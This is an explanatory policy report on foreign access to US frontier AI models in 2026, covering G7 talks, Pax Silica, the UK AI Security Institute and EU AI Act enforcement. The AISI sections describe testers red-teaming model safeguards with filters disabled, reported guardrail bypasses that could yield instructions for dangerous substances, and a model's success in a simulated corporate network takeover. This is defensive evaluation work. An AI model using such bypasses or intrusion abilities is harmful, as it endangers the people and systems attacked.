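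Britain had hoped for better treatment than its neighbours. New Statesman (2026) reports that some opponents of Brexit privately welcomed being outside the EU because Britain could strike its own deals with Washington on computing power and access to models. It also says that the US-UK Tech Prosperity Deal, a plan for closer cooperation on science and technology, was "still on ice".

### Countries or companies

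Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026) cites three diplomatic sources on the proposal at Evian to give a limited number of "trusted partners" access to American frontier models and exempt them from the ban on foreigners. Delegates raised the idea mainly with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on the sidelines of Monday's opening dinner. The sources did not name the delegations. A diplomat quoted in Arab News' *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models* said the partners could be countries or companies.

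The phrase was already in American use, in President Trump's executive order of 2 June.

Whether Washington accepted countries or companies as trusted partners would have mattered a great deal to the Lyon firm. If France had become a trusted partner, the firm could have expected its access back without applying. Anthropic would first have needed a way to check that its French customers were French, which it lacked in June, and someone would have had to decide whether the firm's Moroccan engineer counted. If companies had been the partners, Anthropic would have known who each user was, but the Lyon firm would have needed a place on the list. An engineering company that uses Claude to check contracts would rank far below a bank or a power-grid operator.

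The French technology site Clubic points out that, under either version, Washington would have defined the status and could have revoked it on its own. The proposal as reported would have restored access without giving anyone a right to be heard before losing it again.

### Three arguments for sharing

The diplomats mainly argued that broader access would let G7 countries use the models to strengthen their cyber defences against rivals such as China. This was a shrewd argument because Lutnick had justified the order by citing the risk that Chinese or Russian military intelligence would obtain the models. According to Clubic, Narendra Modi, India's prime minister and a guest at the summit, made a similar point about protecting critical infrastructure. The argument is strong for giving access to a known electricity company but weak for giving it to the general public, since each new user also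 adds some risk.

Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, appealed to American self-interest. She told the summit's lunch on AI that Europe and America use each other's technology and that "our financial systems are interconnected", according to a Reuters report carried by Japan Today. If criminals broke into a Frankfurt bank that had been unable to test its own code, the missed payments could affect JPMorgan Chase, which had been testing its code with an earlier Mythos model since April. Protecting the Frankfurt bank would therefore also protect the American one. This argument applies to large banks and exchanges, but not to the firm in Lyon.

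President Macron said it was in Washington's interest to share Mythos more widely, because nobody would buy American AI if they feared that someone could shut it off at any moment.

Customers often stay with a supplier they distrust when the alternatives are worse. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told Axios that Chinese models, especially open ones, would be an attractive back-up for some uses. But he said no other country was close enough in data centres or chips to make the administration reconsider. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) also cites a warning from Gartner, a research firm, that the crackdown was the first time a government had blocked an AI model customers were already using, and probably not the last.

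The Lyon firm would most likely keep Claude and install an open-weight model beside it. Anthropic would lose some revenue if the firm moved part of its work to that model, but the Commerce Department would lose nothing directly.

Other leaders asked for access while also planning to need it less. Friedrich Merz, the German chancellor, hoped for intensive coordination with Washington but said Europe also had to catch up, according to The National, an Emirati newspaper. Canada, in Hirschman's terms, was using voice while preparing for exit. Its prime minister, Mark Carney, said in Dublin on his way to Evian that sovereignty required "unhindered access to AI" and spoke of a need to "build out and diversify". Associated Press' *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (2026) mentions a Canadian plan, announced earlier that month, to help middle powers develop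 an alternative to the largest AI companies.

### The company chiefs' coalition

On Wednesday 17 June, Trump, Lutnick, Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had lunch with the other leaders and about a dozen technology executives. Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis called there for a US-led coalition to shape international rules for AI. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*, cites two anonymous people who spoke to CNBC for this account. According to Quartz (2026), Amodei wanted allied countries to jointly restrict chip sales to China and agree on common rules for who may use the strongest models.

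Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed an international forum for testing and urged governments not to leave the rules to companies like his. Describing the idea to reporters afterwards, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said that democratic countries could agree on safety standards under American leadership, and that these would be "an avenue or pathway" to continued access (Axios, *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules*, 2026).

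Lehane's version might have given foreign governments more than trusted-partner status. If France helped write a standard on which faults justify withdrawing a model, it would be heard before the next withdrawal, provided Washington followed the standard. Nothing reported from the lunch suggests that Washington offered to do so. Carney accepted that the United States could lead, but the meeting produced no binding commitments, according to Constantin.

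The executives also had commercial interests. Anthropic had lost its two best models five days earlier and needed foreign governments to stay interested in those models. Two smaller companies at the table, France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere, preferred independence and sell alternatives to American AI. Clubic reports that Mistral's Arthur Mensch thought the main question for other countries was control over their own AI supply chain, and that Cohere's Aidan Gomez said dependence on a few American groups harmed allies' resilience and sovereignty.

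### After the summit

In their joint statement, the G7 leaders assigned finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts to assess how frontier models might affect financial stability, productivity and labour markets. Von der Leyen's point about linked financial systems therefore led to a study, but the leaders reached no agreement on trusted partners. The White House said only that it kept an open line to its allies. As of 22 June, Washington had still made no commitments, according to *Anthropic Fable 5 Withdrawal Exposes Sovereign AI Risks* (Chandler, 2026).

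Macron had said on the last day that he expected progress on broadening access in the coming weeks. This did not contradict the reported refusals, because officials had rejected a special exemption for Britain, while Macron was talking about access in general. He was right about the timing, since the department lifted its order thirteen days later. But it lifted the order for everyone, in return for commitments from Anthropic, and created no special status for allied countries. Officials had predicted this more accurately when they told the press to expect a global rollback.

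After the order ended, the administration was still keeping the most powerful models from allies, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2 July 2026). European Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said he looked forward to "intensifying" talks with Anthropic about Mythos, although the company had reportedly given the EU's cybersecurity agency access in June. Meanwhile, the EU could use OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber.

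Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) called the administration's approach volatile and argued that it undercut global safety and governance. Volatility is a problem for anyone seeking trusted status, because that status is useful only if later officials honor it.

### Europe joins Pax Silica

On 23 June, with the order still in force, the EU joined Pax Silica, a group the US State Department launched the previous December to secure supplies for AI, from minerals to chips and data centres. Germany, Greece and the Netherlands signed the group's founding text the same day, according to the Polish news site XYZ's *UE podpisała deklarację w sprawie przystąpienia do amerykańskiej inicjatywy Pax Silica*.

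European governments had argued over whether to join. Euronews (2026) reported that Germany, Italy and the Netherlands were firmly in favour, while France and several other governments asked who would govern the group and whether it might restrict the EU's own export controls. Agence Europe's *EU Member States set to authorise Commission to have EU join US* describes the assurances that settled the matter, namely that the founding declaration is not legally binding and does not affect the EU's regulatory autonomy.

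The Commission also planned to ask the United States to confirm that Europe would get advanced chips without export restrictions, based on an EU-US joint statement of August 2025. Agence Europe reports no similar request about models, which is unsurprising because governments settled these terms more than a week before the order on Fable and Mythos. The declaration is non-binding, so it cannot constrain either the EU's export controls or BIS.

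*Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that the Dutch trade minister signed the pact in Washington the same week the Netherlands was lobbying there against a bill that would let the United States block ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-printing machines, from selling some of its machines to China. The Netherlands had to lobby Congress even though it controls an input that American chip companies need.

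Jacob Helberg, the State Department official behind Pax Silica, wanted something more agile than the G7 or the G20, according to ABC Color's *La alianza de EE.UU. para suministros de IA frente a China crece* (2026). At Pax Silica's June summit, 35 signatories, some apparently from industry, endorsed a statement on AI opportunity. They promised to favour regulation that helps innovation and to mobilise private companies.

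Pax Silica has 24 member countries plus the EU and Taiwan, according to Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, which also notes criticism that the group is unfocused, centred on the United States and inconsistent about whom it admits. Canada is not a member, although Carney had just endorsed American leadership. According to the Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica*, the group separates allies, who help to build the technology, from clients, who can buy chips and services through a transactional relationship. In June, though, the Commerce Department had cut off both.

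### The San Francisco Declaration

On 15 November 2026, Helberg gathered some of the members in San Francisco to sign a second text. The signatories were the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. The text, printed in full in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), uses the term "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred name for AI. A footnote states that some participants use the term to mean artificial intelligence.

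The declaration mentions access once, in the preamble, where the signatories recognise the importance of promoting "mutually beneficial access to emerging technologies" alongside innovation, trusted partnerships and resilient supply chains. The main part of the declaration is about protection. It defines sensitive technologies, including software and knowledge, by the harm that could follow from theft, "unauthorized transfer or misuse". It also defines the critical infrastructure behind AI supply chains, such as ports, communications networks and energy systems, and describes safeguarding these technologies and infrastructure as a shared endeavour.

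If the Commerce Department repeated its June order next spring, a British minister could cite the declaration's preamble to say that Britain had expected access, but nobody has promised to provide it. The Americans could answer that a frontier model is software whose misuse threatens national security, and that the signatories affirmed the importance of cooperating to enforce their "respective policies" on such technology. The minister might then cite the passages against economic coercion and excessive dependence, which fit the case rather well. The declaration does not require signatories to warn or consult one another, and it provides no body to which Britain could complain.

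Even the duties to protect technology are loose, because the signatories mostly declare a common understanding. Cooperation on enforcement would still help the United States most, since it has the most powerful models and sets the controls on them.

The signatories also proposed five working groups, covering policies that favour innovation, the use of AI in key sectors, supply chains, "safe harbors" and security hubs, and the security and resilience of AI. Access to models is not listed, though the last group could take it up. *Omran Sharaf participates in Pax Silica Founders Retreat in San Francisco* (2026), from the Emirati state news agency WAM, reports that participants discussed what the groups could deliver within six months. If the groups meet regularly, members will at least have officials in Washington whose job is to listen to them.

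Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) points out that the declaration leaves open how it will be carried out. The State Department announced in March that it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund, but the records Bureaucracy Times examined did not show how much of this money the department had received or spent.

Singapore is an early case of a signatory facing new US chip restrictions despite its membership. In the same month, BIS put it among the five countries whose buyers now need licences for advanced chips. The chip rule and the declaration come from different departments, and BIS was worried about smuggling, which the declaration also opposes.

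Helberg told the Financial Times that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission would sign the following week, according to News' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026). No report in English, Dutch or German by early December indicates that any of them did. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) does announce a signature, but that notice is from June and concerns the founding text.

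### The Emirati demand and the planned EU dialogue

The United Arab Emirates asked for something closer to a say in these decisions. Omran Sharaf, its assistant foreign minister for advanced technology, told Axios in early July that trusted and strategic partners should be "included in the process". He said they could then apply similar standards to the technology "rather than having something that gets imposed".

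Sharaf's request concerns how the United States makes its controls, whereas the delegations at Evian wanted an exemption from one. In return, partners would enforce the same controls, which would close a route by which the models could leak. The obstacle is that Washington would have to share its reasons early, and in June it presented its evidence only orally, even to Anthropic.

The Emirates already had close ties with the United States on AI. It had joined Pax Silica at the start of the year, and in April the two countries held the first meeting of a joint AI working group, as The National reported. Judging by Sharaf's complaint, these ties were not enough to get the Emirates advance warning in June.

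The EU was seeking its own regular channel. According to Axios, a European delegation was in the United States in early July to settle the scope of a technology dialogue and how often and at what level it would meet. The dialogue was expected to cover frontier models, chip supply chains and cybersecurity. Regnier said beforehand that the EU's own legislation was not up for negotiation.

The frequency and level of these meetings would matter more than the agenda. A quarterly meeting of officials would not help if a letter restricting access took effect the day it arrived. A named contact in the Commerce Department whom the Commission could telephone that day might help, especially if the department agreed to call first. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has no legal duty to do so, so advance calls would be voluntary unless Congress or the President required them.

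The United States has discussed a warning system of this general kind with China. In September, Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng talked about an emergency mechanism for notifying each other of serious AI incidents, according to Reuters reports cited by VOA (2026). The mechanism was not yet working in November. It would cover accidents and misunderstandings, but probably not a decision to cut off customers.

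A.J. Bhadelia, who handles government affairs at Cohere, told Axios that governments were deciding to join Pax Silica, work with American suppliers where possible and "build around what we can't".

### Countries with no forum

Most countries had no prospect of a reply if they made requests like those of Britain and the Emirates. Brazil, India, Kenya and South Korea attended parts of the Evian summit as guests. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) lists India and South Korea as members, but not Brazil, Kenya or any other African country. Nigeria, Indonesia, Pakistan and Bangladesh are missing from both the summit and the list. The newspaper names only 20 countries besides the EU, while Bean counts 24, so one or two of the absent countries may have joined the consortium.

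Indonesia can comment formally on US chip policy because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is accepting comments on the November rule until January. There is no such process for AI models. If a hospital in Lagos loses access to a US-hosted model, the Nigerian government can contact the US embassy or the company, but neither is required to respond.

The United Nations does include these countries. In 2024 it adopted the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation, and in 2025 the General Assembly created a Global Dialogue on AI Governance that is open to all member states. Nigeria can object there to US cut-offs of AI access, but it cannot make the Commerce Department delay one, because the dialogue is only for discussion.

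Helberg presents Pax Silica as part of an American alternative to the Compact. According to XYZ, he dislikes the Compact's emphasis on digital sovereignty because it can lead countries to invest in duplicate, inefficient systems. A duplicate system is wasteful while the American one remains available, but it is the only fallback for a country without a forum if access ends.

One series of AI summits has a wider membership than the G7 or Pax Silica, but it deals with military uses. The *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), from Spain's Foreign Ministry, lists the 45 countries that had endorsed the latest summit's final document. They include Ghana, Kenya, Morocco, Pakistan and Senegal, but not the United States.

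## Britain's AI Security Institute and testing before release

Britain's request for an exemption from the June order failed, but Britain already had a form of access that few other foreign governments had. Its AI Security Institute (AISI) tests American frontier models for risks before their makers release them. This access does not allow anyone in Britain to use the models for their own work, and it gives Britain no say in who may.

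The institute began in 2023 as a government taskforce. According to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*, by April 2026 it had £100 million in public funding and more than 100 technical staff, and had recruited researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It had tested at least 16 models, including three frontier models before their public launch.

### What the companies have agreed to

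The companies give access voluntarily, and the memoranda they have signed with the British government commit them to little. The *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology [DSIT], 2025) provides for a continuing "research collaboration" with the institute on capabilities and security risks, but contains nothing about supplying models before release. OpenAI's commitment is vaguer, since under the *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (DSIT, 2025) the partnership "may include" a new programme for sharing technical information.

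Google made the firmest promise. In DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025), which runs for 36 months, the company agreed to give the institute "priority technical access to its frontier models". The text does not define "priority", and all three memoranda are expressly voluntary and not legally binding, so the government could not sue for breach of contract if Google stopped supplying models.

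According to AISI, the British and American institutes agreed in April 2024 to test models jointly and share access to them. The Tech Prosperity Deal of September 2025 also covers the two institutes, but the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding* mentions only standards for measuring models, a better understanding of the most advanced ones, and exchanges of staff. The memorandum leaves existing agreements unchanged and creates no legal obligations, and either government can end it by written notice. It does not require Washington to warn Britain before restricting a model.

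### What the institute receives and gives back

eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* describes what Anthropic said in September 2025 about its work with government testers. They had received systems at several stages of development, configurations that the public never sees, and internal security information. The lawyer Tom Whittaker (Whittaker, in *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*) describes a similar voluntary collaboration between OpenAI and the British and American institutes.

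AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute often tests models with some safety filters disabled and access to the open internet. A test with every filter on would show how well the filters work, but not what the model could do for someone who got past them.

In return, the companies learn where their safeguards fail. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, testers from the institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), attacked several versions of the filters on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before deployment and found a range of vulnerabilities. Testers can still find faults after a launch, but eWeek points out that by then the company can no longer change its safeguards before anyone uses the model.

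### Mythos Preview

The institute published its results on Claude Mythos Preview less than a week after Anthropic announced the model in April 2026. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* covers two kinds of test. In the first, a model has to break into a target system and retrieve a hidden "flag". Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of attempts at expert-level tasks. No model had completed a task at that level before April 2025.

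The second test was a simulated attack on a company's network, with 32 steps from first reconnaissance to full takeover. The institute estimates that the attack would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview failed a separate test involving industrial control systems, but it got stuck on the simulation's ordinary office computers, so the test provided little evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

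The simulated company had no staff defending its network, and the test did not penalize the model for setting off alarms. AISI therefore could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended network.

British ministers immediately used the findings in the UK government's *AI cyber threats open letter to business leaders*, which reported the institute's assessment that frontier models' capabilities were doubling every four months, compared with an earlier figure of eight. At that time, Germany's cybersecurity agency was talking to Anthropic about the model but had not been able to test it.

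The findings helped British companies much less than access to the model would have. A bank in Manchester could learn from the evaluation that an attacker with Mythos Preview could probably take over a small, weakly defended network, and could follow the institute's advice to install updates and restrict access. But the bank could not use the model to search its own payment software for holes, as JPMorgan Chase could, because the institute had the model only for testing.

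The British government has since tried frontier AI on its own systems. In October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said two pilots had identified more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. An evaluation of a model's general abilities would not have identified these vulnerabilities.

### Fable 5 and the limits of advice

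The institute was among the testers who attacked Claude Fable 5's safeguards before its launch in June. Anthropic says the testing took thousands of hours in total and that no tester found a "universal jailbreak", a method that unlocks a very broad range of forbidden uses.

A member of the House of Lords described the results less favourably in a debate on 16 June, recorded in Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The peer said the institute had found ways around the guardrails, including some that could let users extract instructions for producing dangerous substances, and that Anthropic had released the model regardless. The minister confirmed that the institute had tested the models but did not address the claim. Both accounts could be accurate, since a method that works for only one kind of request is not universal.

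The peer wanted the institute to have statutory power to delay or prevent a launch in Britain. The minister replied that the government preferred to leave AI risks to each sector's regulators. Another minister had given much the same answer in July 2025 to a written question printed in Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). The institute can therefore report a fault to the company, publish it or warn British businesses, but it cannot stop a release.

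Testing Fable gave Britain no influence over the order that withdrew the model, and the order interrupted the institute's evaluation. Four days later the minister told the Lords only that the government was "in touch" with Washington and monitoring the situation. Asked whether Britain had sought confirmation that the controls would end if Anthropic fixed the fault, she declined to discuss American export decisions.

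The institute was qualified to judge how serious the bypass found by Amazon's researchers was, one of the main questions in that dispute, but nobody in Washington had any duty to consult it. Other countries' institutes noticed the problem too. At a meeting in Seoul, their delegates called for earlier access to relevant US government information before any similar action, according to *US Mythos restrictions unsettle AI safety institutes, South Korean official says* (Yoo, 2026).

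### The September request

On 1 September Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to approved American organisations only. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reports that this was the first time the company had left the institute out of pre-release testing. Officials in London didn't know why, and some suspected, without confirmation, that the US government had asked for it, according to a Financial Times report relayed in *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели* on the Azerbaijani news site Minval Politika.

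Politico reported the likely explanation on 24 September. According to its report, summarised in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until the United States had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day.

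A senior administration official told Politico that the administration wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models. An official had defended the June order in similar terms. This reasoning has some merit, since each extra recipient adds some risk. But the institute also finds faults that endanger American users, and a later start gives it less time to find them before release.

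The official added that the companies were American and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". That is hard to reconcile with the institute's earlier testing, unless American testers had always gone first and no one had mentioned it. The institute had tested Fable 5 and Mythos 5 before their launch in June and, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* calls the request a change of policy.

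It was a request, and no report mentions a legal power behind it. Anthropic could in principle have refused. But the Commerce Department had shut down Anthropic's two best models three months earlier and reserved the right to do so again, so refusing would have been a considerable risk. Anthropic appeared to comply, and said it was working with the US government to extend access to partners at home and abroad as quickly as possible.

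The British government responded mildly in public, stressing that the institute still worked closely with Washington and the companies, and officials played down the effect. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, had already acknowledged in a letter to a parliamentary committee that it lacked access to Mythos 5.1, but cited the GPT-6 Astra tests as evidence that its "trusted relationships" still worked.

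The timing was awkward for Andy Burnham, who had become prime minister since Starmer's request in June. He had met President Trump in New York on 22 September, two days before Politico's report, and spent that week proposing that the institute take a leading role in international AI safety. Trump dismissed worldwide regulation as a "globalist scheme".

### The reversal in October

On 11 October The Telegraph reported that the administration had dropped the request. Narayan confirmed the next day that the institute would be able to test the latest models before release.

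Little is known about why the White House restored the UK's access. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*, following The Telegraph, attributes the change to lobbying by Narayan. In his speech, Narayan credited a recent summit with King Charles III, which he said had helped ministers and technology executives to talk. Both explanations come from the British side, which had an interest in presenting the outcome as a diplomatic success. According to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment.

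Other developments may have made it easier for Washington to agree. Five days before The Telegraph's report, Anthropic began accepting applications for Mythos 5.1 from abroad. It would have been odd to let a French security team use the model while withholding it from Britain's official testers. Washington may also have finished its own review by then, so its stated reason for holding the model back would no longer have applied.

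It was also easier to make an exception for the institute than for Britain as a whole. In June Anthropic couldn't tell British users from others, but it could identify a single government body.

Narayan told Bloomberg he was very confident that the institute would test the latest generation of models, but said a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", NDTV Profit reports. No report mentions a written commitment from Washington.

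### Why the role was easy to suspend

The institute's position depends on its skill and the companies' consent. Its skill had not declined in September, and no report suggests that Anthropic or OpenAI wanted to stop working with it. The White House, which is not a party to either company's memorandum, interrupted the institute's access by speaking to the companies. Britain had no hearing beforehand and no way to appeal, and it regained access by lobbying.

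A British law requiring tests before release would change this only in part. A company launching in Britain would have a legal reason to resist a similar request, and it could tell Washington that it would lose British sales by complying. But Anthropic had not offered Mythos 5.1 to anyone in Britain, so a regulator had no British launch to hold up. Britain would need a commitment from the US government itself to protect the institute's access in such a case. The closest it has is the 2024 agreement between the two institutes to share access to models, which did not prevent the request.

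Britain is also trying to gain leverage through AI hardware. The minister who answered the Lords in June described a £1.1 billion hardware plan, including up to £400 million to buy new types of chip, and said the aim was to supply technologies that "no one else can do without". The Netherlands already supplies such a technology, ASML's chipmaking machines, but still had to lobby Congress.

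## The European Union's use of market rules and alternative suppliers

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to inspect the most capable AI models, fine their makers and take a model off the European market. British ministers declined to create this kind of power over AI releases. The EU is also trying to build up alternatives to American models, so that its users would lose less if their access to them ended.

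### What the Commission can demand

The EU's powers come from the AI Act of 2024, whose rules on general-purpose models cover systems such as Claude that can do many kinds of task. The rules apply to any company offering such a model in the EU, wherever it is based, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models*. Makers of the most advanced models must assess and reduce "systemic risks", roughly dangers to health, safety or society large enough to affect the whole EU market.

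The AI Office, a department of the European Commission, handles most of the Commission's enforcement of the EU AI Act. It starts with informal talks, which Commission guidance calls its "first tool of choice". If talks with Anthropic about Claude failed, the Commission could request documents under Article 91 of the Act. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that such a request must state its purpose, set a deadline and warn of fines for wrong or incomplete answers.

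If the answers were insufficient, the AI Office could evaluate the model itself under Article 92, after consulting a board of member-state representatives. It could also go straight to an evaluation to investigate a systemic risk, for instance after an alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists. The European Commission's *Article 92* mentions access through programming interfaces and to source code. The much more specific procedural rules that followed in July, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), let inspectors ask for the model's parameters, access to the machines that host it and everything the maker's employees can reach. Inspectors may also make the company switch off logs that would show what they did.

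After that, the Commission could ask Anthropic to comply with the Act, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall Claude. If a company offers commitments during talks, Article 93 of the Act also lets the Commission make them binding.

Although the Act calls these steps requests, Article 101 lets the European Commission fine a company that refuses one up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous year, or €15 million if that is more. Anthropic had sales of $4.6 billion in 2025, so a fine imposed in 2026 could reach about $138 million, or roughly 9% of its 2025 sales outside the United States. The ceiling will be considerably higher for fines imposed in 2027, which will be based on 2026 turnover.

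A company facing a fine has rights that Anthropic lacked when the Commerce Department wrote to it in June. The Commission must send its preliminary findings, allow at least 21 days for a reply and open its file to the company's outside lawyers. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. In urgent cases, however, the Commission can order interim measures before it opens proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. It needs only a provisional finding that the company broke the Act and a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest.

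European businesses that build products on a model also have a small formal role. They can complain to the Commission that the model's maker is breaking the Act, and the Commission must hear them before it closes a case that began with their complaint. A French company selling legal software based on Claude could use this procedure, but a maker does not obviously breach the Act by withdrawing its model.

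### Why the Act cannot keep a model available

The Commission's strongest sanction is removing a model from the market, but the Lyon firm that uses Claude to check contracts wants Claude to stay available. The enforcement articles do not let the Commission order a company to start or continue selling a model in Europe, and they give it no authority over BIS.

The Commission's powers are less clear when a company lets only a few organisations use a model. Before the powers took effect, The Next Web wrote that the Act gave European regulators no way to force an American firm to hand over its strongest model. According to Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told the European Parliament that access would become mandatory "where necessary" from August.

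Virkkunen is right about a model on sale in Europe, but the article's argument holds for a model that no European can get. Mythos falls between these cases because Anthropic had admitted some European organisations to Project Glasswing. The Commission could argue that supplying even a few of them put the model on the EU market, and Anthropic could reply that a restricted security programme is not a market release. If the Commission won, each European organisation Anthropic admitted would strengthen Europe's claim to inspect the model, which might make the company slower to admit others.

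Any access gained under Article 92 would go to the AI Office or experts it appoints, for testing the model. A bank in Frankfurt could not use that access to look for security flaws in its payment software.

### What ENISA had in June

Access by the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, to US models gives a first indication of how effective the new powers are. On 10 September the Commission confirmed that ENISA was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, so ENISA had access within about a week, whereas it had waited far longer for Mythos.

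Reports from June disagree about whether ENISA already had the model. The payments news site PYMNTS reported that the agency had received access around the time Glasswing expanded. A summary of Constantin (2026), in *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order*, says the 12 June order "cut off" ENISA. If both were right, the agency had access and lost it.

In June, ENISA lost the prospect of access to Anthropic's Mythos model, but no access it already had. An ENISA official said early that month that the agency had no active access, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*. Anthropic's invitation had followed a meeting in San Francisco on 29 May, and the EU still had to set up safeguards. A source close to the talks told Pisonero Hernández, in *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*, that the priority was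 to agree on terms for "future access". Anthropic and ENISA were to meet again on 18 June, which they had arranged before the American order, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency to meet Anthropic under a US export cloud*.

Bloomberg reported at the time that some organisations already using Mythos Preview, the April model, kept it after the order, including Cisco and the industrial-security company Dragos. If ENISA and Anthropic had settled their terms two weeks earlier, the agency might have kept the preview too.

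### How long the wait was

Journalists counted the EU's wait for access to Mythos from different dates. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* counted five months from Anthropic's announcement of Mythos. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026) counted from the release of Mythos 5 to selected partners. The headline of BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l'UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026) refers to five months of negotiations, but the article dates the start of discussions to June.

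| Starting point | Days until 10 September |
|---|---|
| Anthropic announces Mythos Preview, 7 April | 156 |
| Meeting that led to the offer, 29 May | 104 |
| Mythos 5 goes to selected partners, 9 June | 93 |
| Commerce Department lifts its order, 30 June | 72 |
| Commission's powers begin, 2 August | 39 |

The first figure is the fairest measure of how long European defenders lagged behind the first American users. The 104-day figure is a better measure for the negotiations, because it starts when there was something to negotiate. The American order was in force for only 18 of those days.

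### Why access came in September

In the spring, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that once its new powers began, the Commission would "ensure to receive, if needed", access to Mythos, according to IAPP, a professional body for privacy specialists. ENISA got the model 39 days after the powers began.

But Anthropic had made its offer two months before the powers began, and no report mentions a formal demand under Article 92. Regnier credited "constructive engagement". The Next Web misreads ENISA's access as an early use of Article 55, which sets duties for the makers of the riskiest models. ENISA does not enforce the Act against those makers. The Commission has not said whether its pressure made a difference.

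Mythos 5.1 is the clearest evidence against the Commission's powers as an explanation. Anthropic released it on 1 September, a month after the Commission gained those powers, but ENISA did not get it. Anthropic was giving that version only to approved American organisations, and the White House was asking companies to hold new models back from British testers.

Commercial interest explains why companies offered access. OpenAI had approached the EU in the spring, and *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* (Newman, 2026) reports that OpenAI had given ENISA GPT-5.6-Cyber before GPT-6 Astra. A company that wants European banks and ministries as customers gains from a good relationship with their security agency. Anthropic had the same interest but did not give ENISA access until September. The two models also differed, since Anthropic had never made Mythos generally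 available.

The American order explains part of the delay, because Anthropic could not have given ENISA Mythos 5 between 12 and 30 June without a licence. Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) reports that foreign institutions' access remained unresolved afterwards, and that Anthropic and the EU had spent months arguing over the type and scope of access. The European side also had its own security work to do.

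On this evidence, American restrictions probably set the earliest possible date, and negotiations over terms took up most of the time after that. The Act may have sped up the talks at the end. An EU official admitted anonymously in October that a similar delay could happen again, according to *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* in The New Indian Express.

### A blueprint for access

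By then, the European Commission had begun to plan for the next case. Its *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published a week after the order ended, says that "non-transparent, foreign-led processes" often determine whether Europeans can get the best models.

Under the plan, a blueprint due by the end of 2026 would set out which European organisations should qualify for restricted models and what security they need. Companies would tell the EU early about planned programmes like Glasswing. The blueprint should also contain contingency measures in case a company or a foreign government withdraws a model. For general use, the Commission will look into buying access jointly with member states.

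If companies followed the blueprint, a French bank would at least know the criteria before applying, and European officials would get notice of a staged release. But according to the plan, the blueprint will create no new obligations for companies, and it cannot create any for the US government. Critics cited by Euronews saw the plan as a typical EU reflex to produce paperwork.

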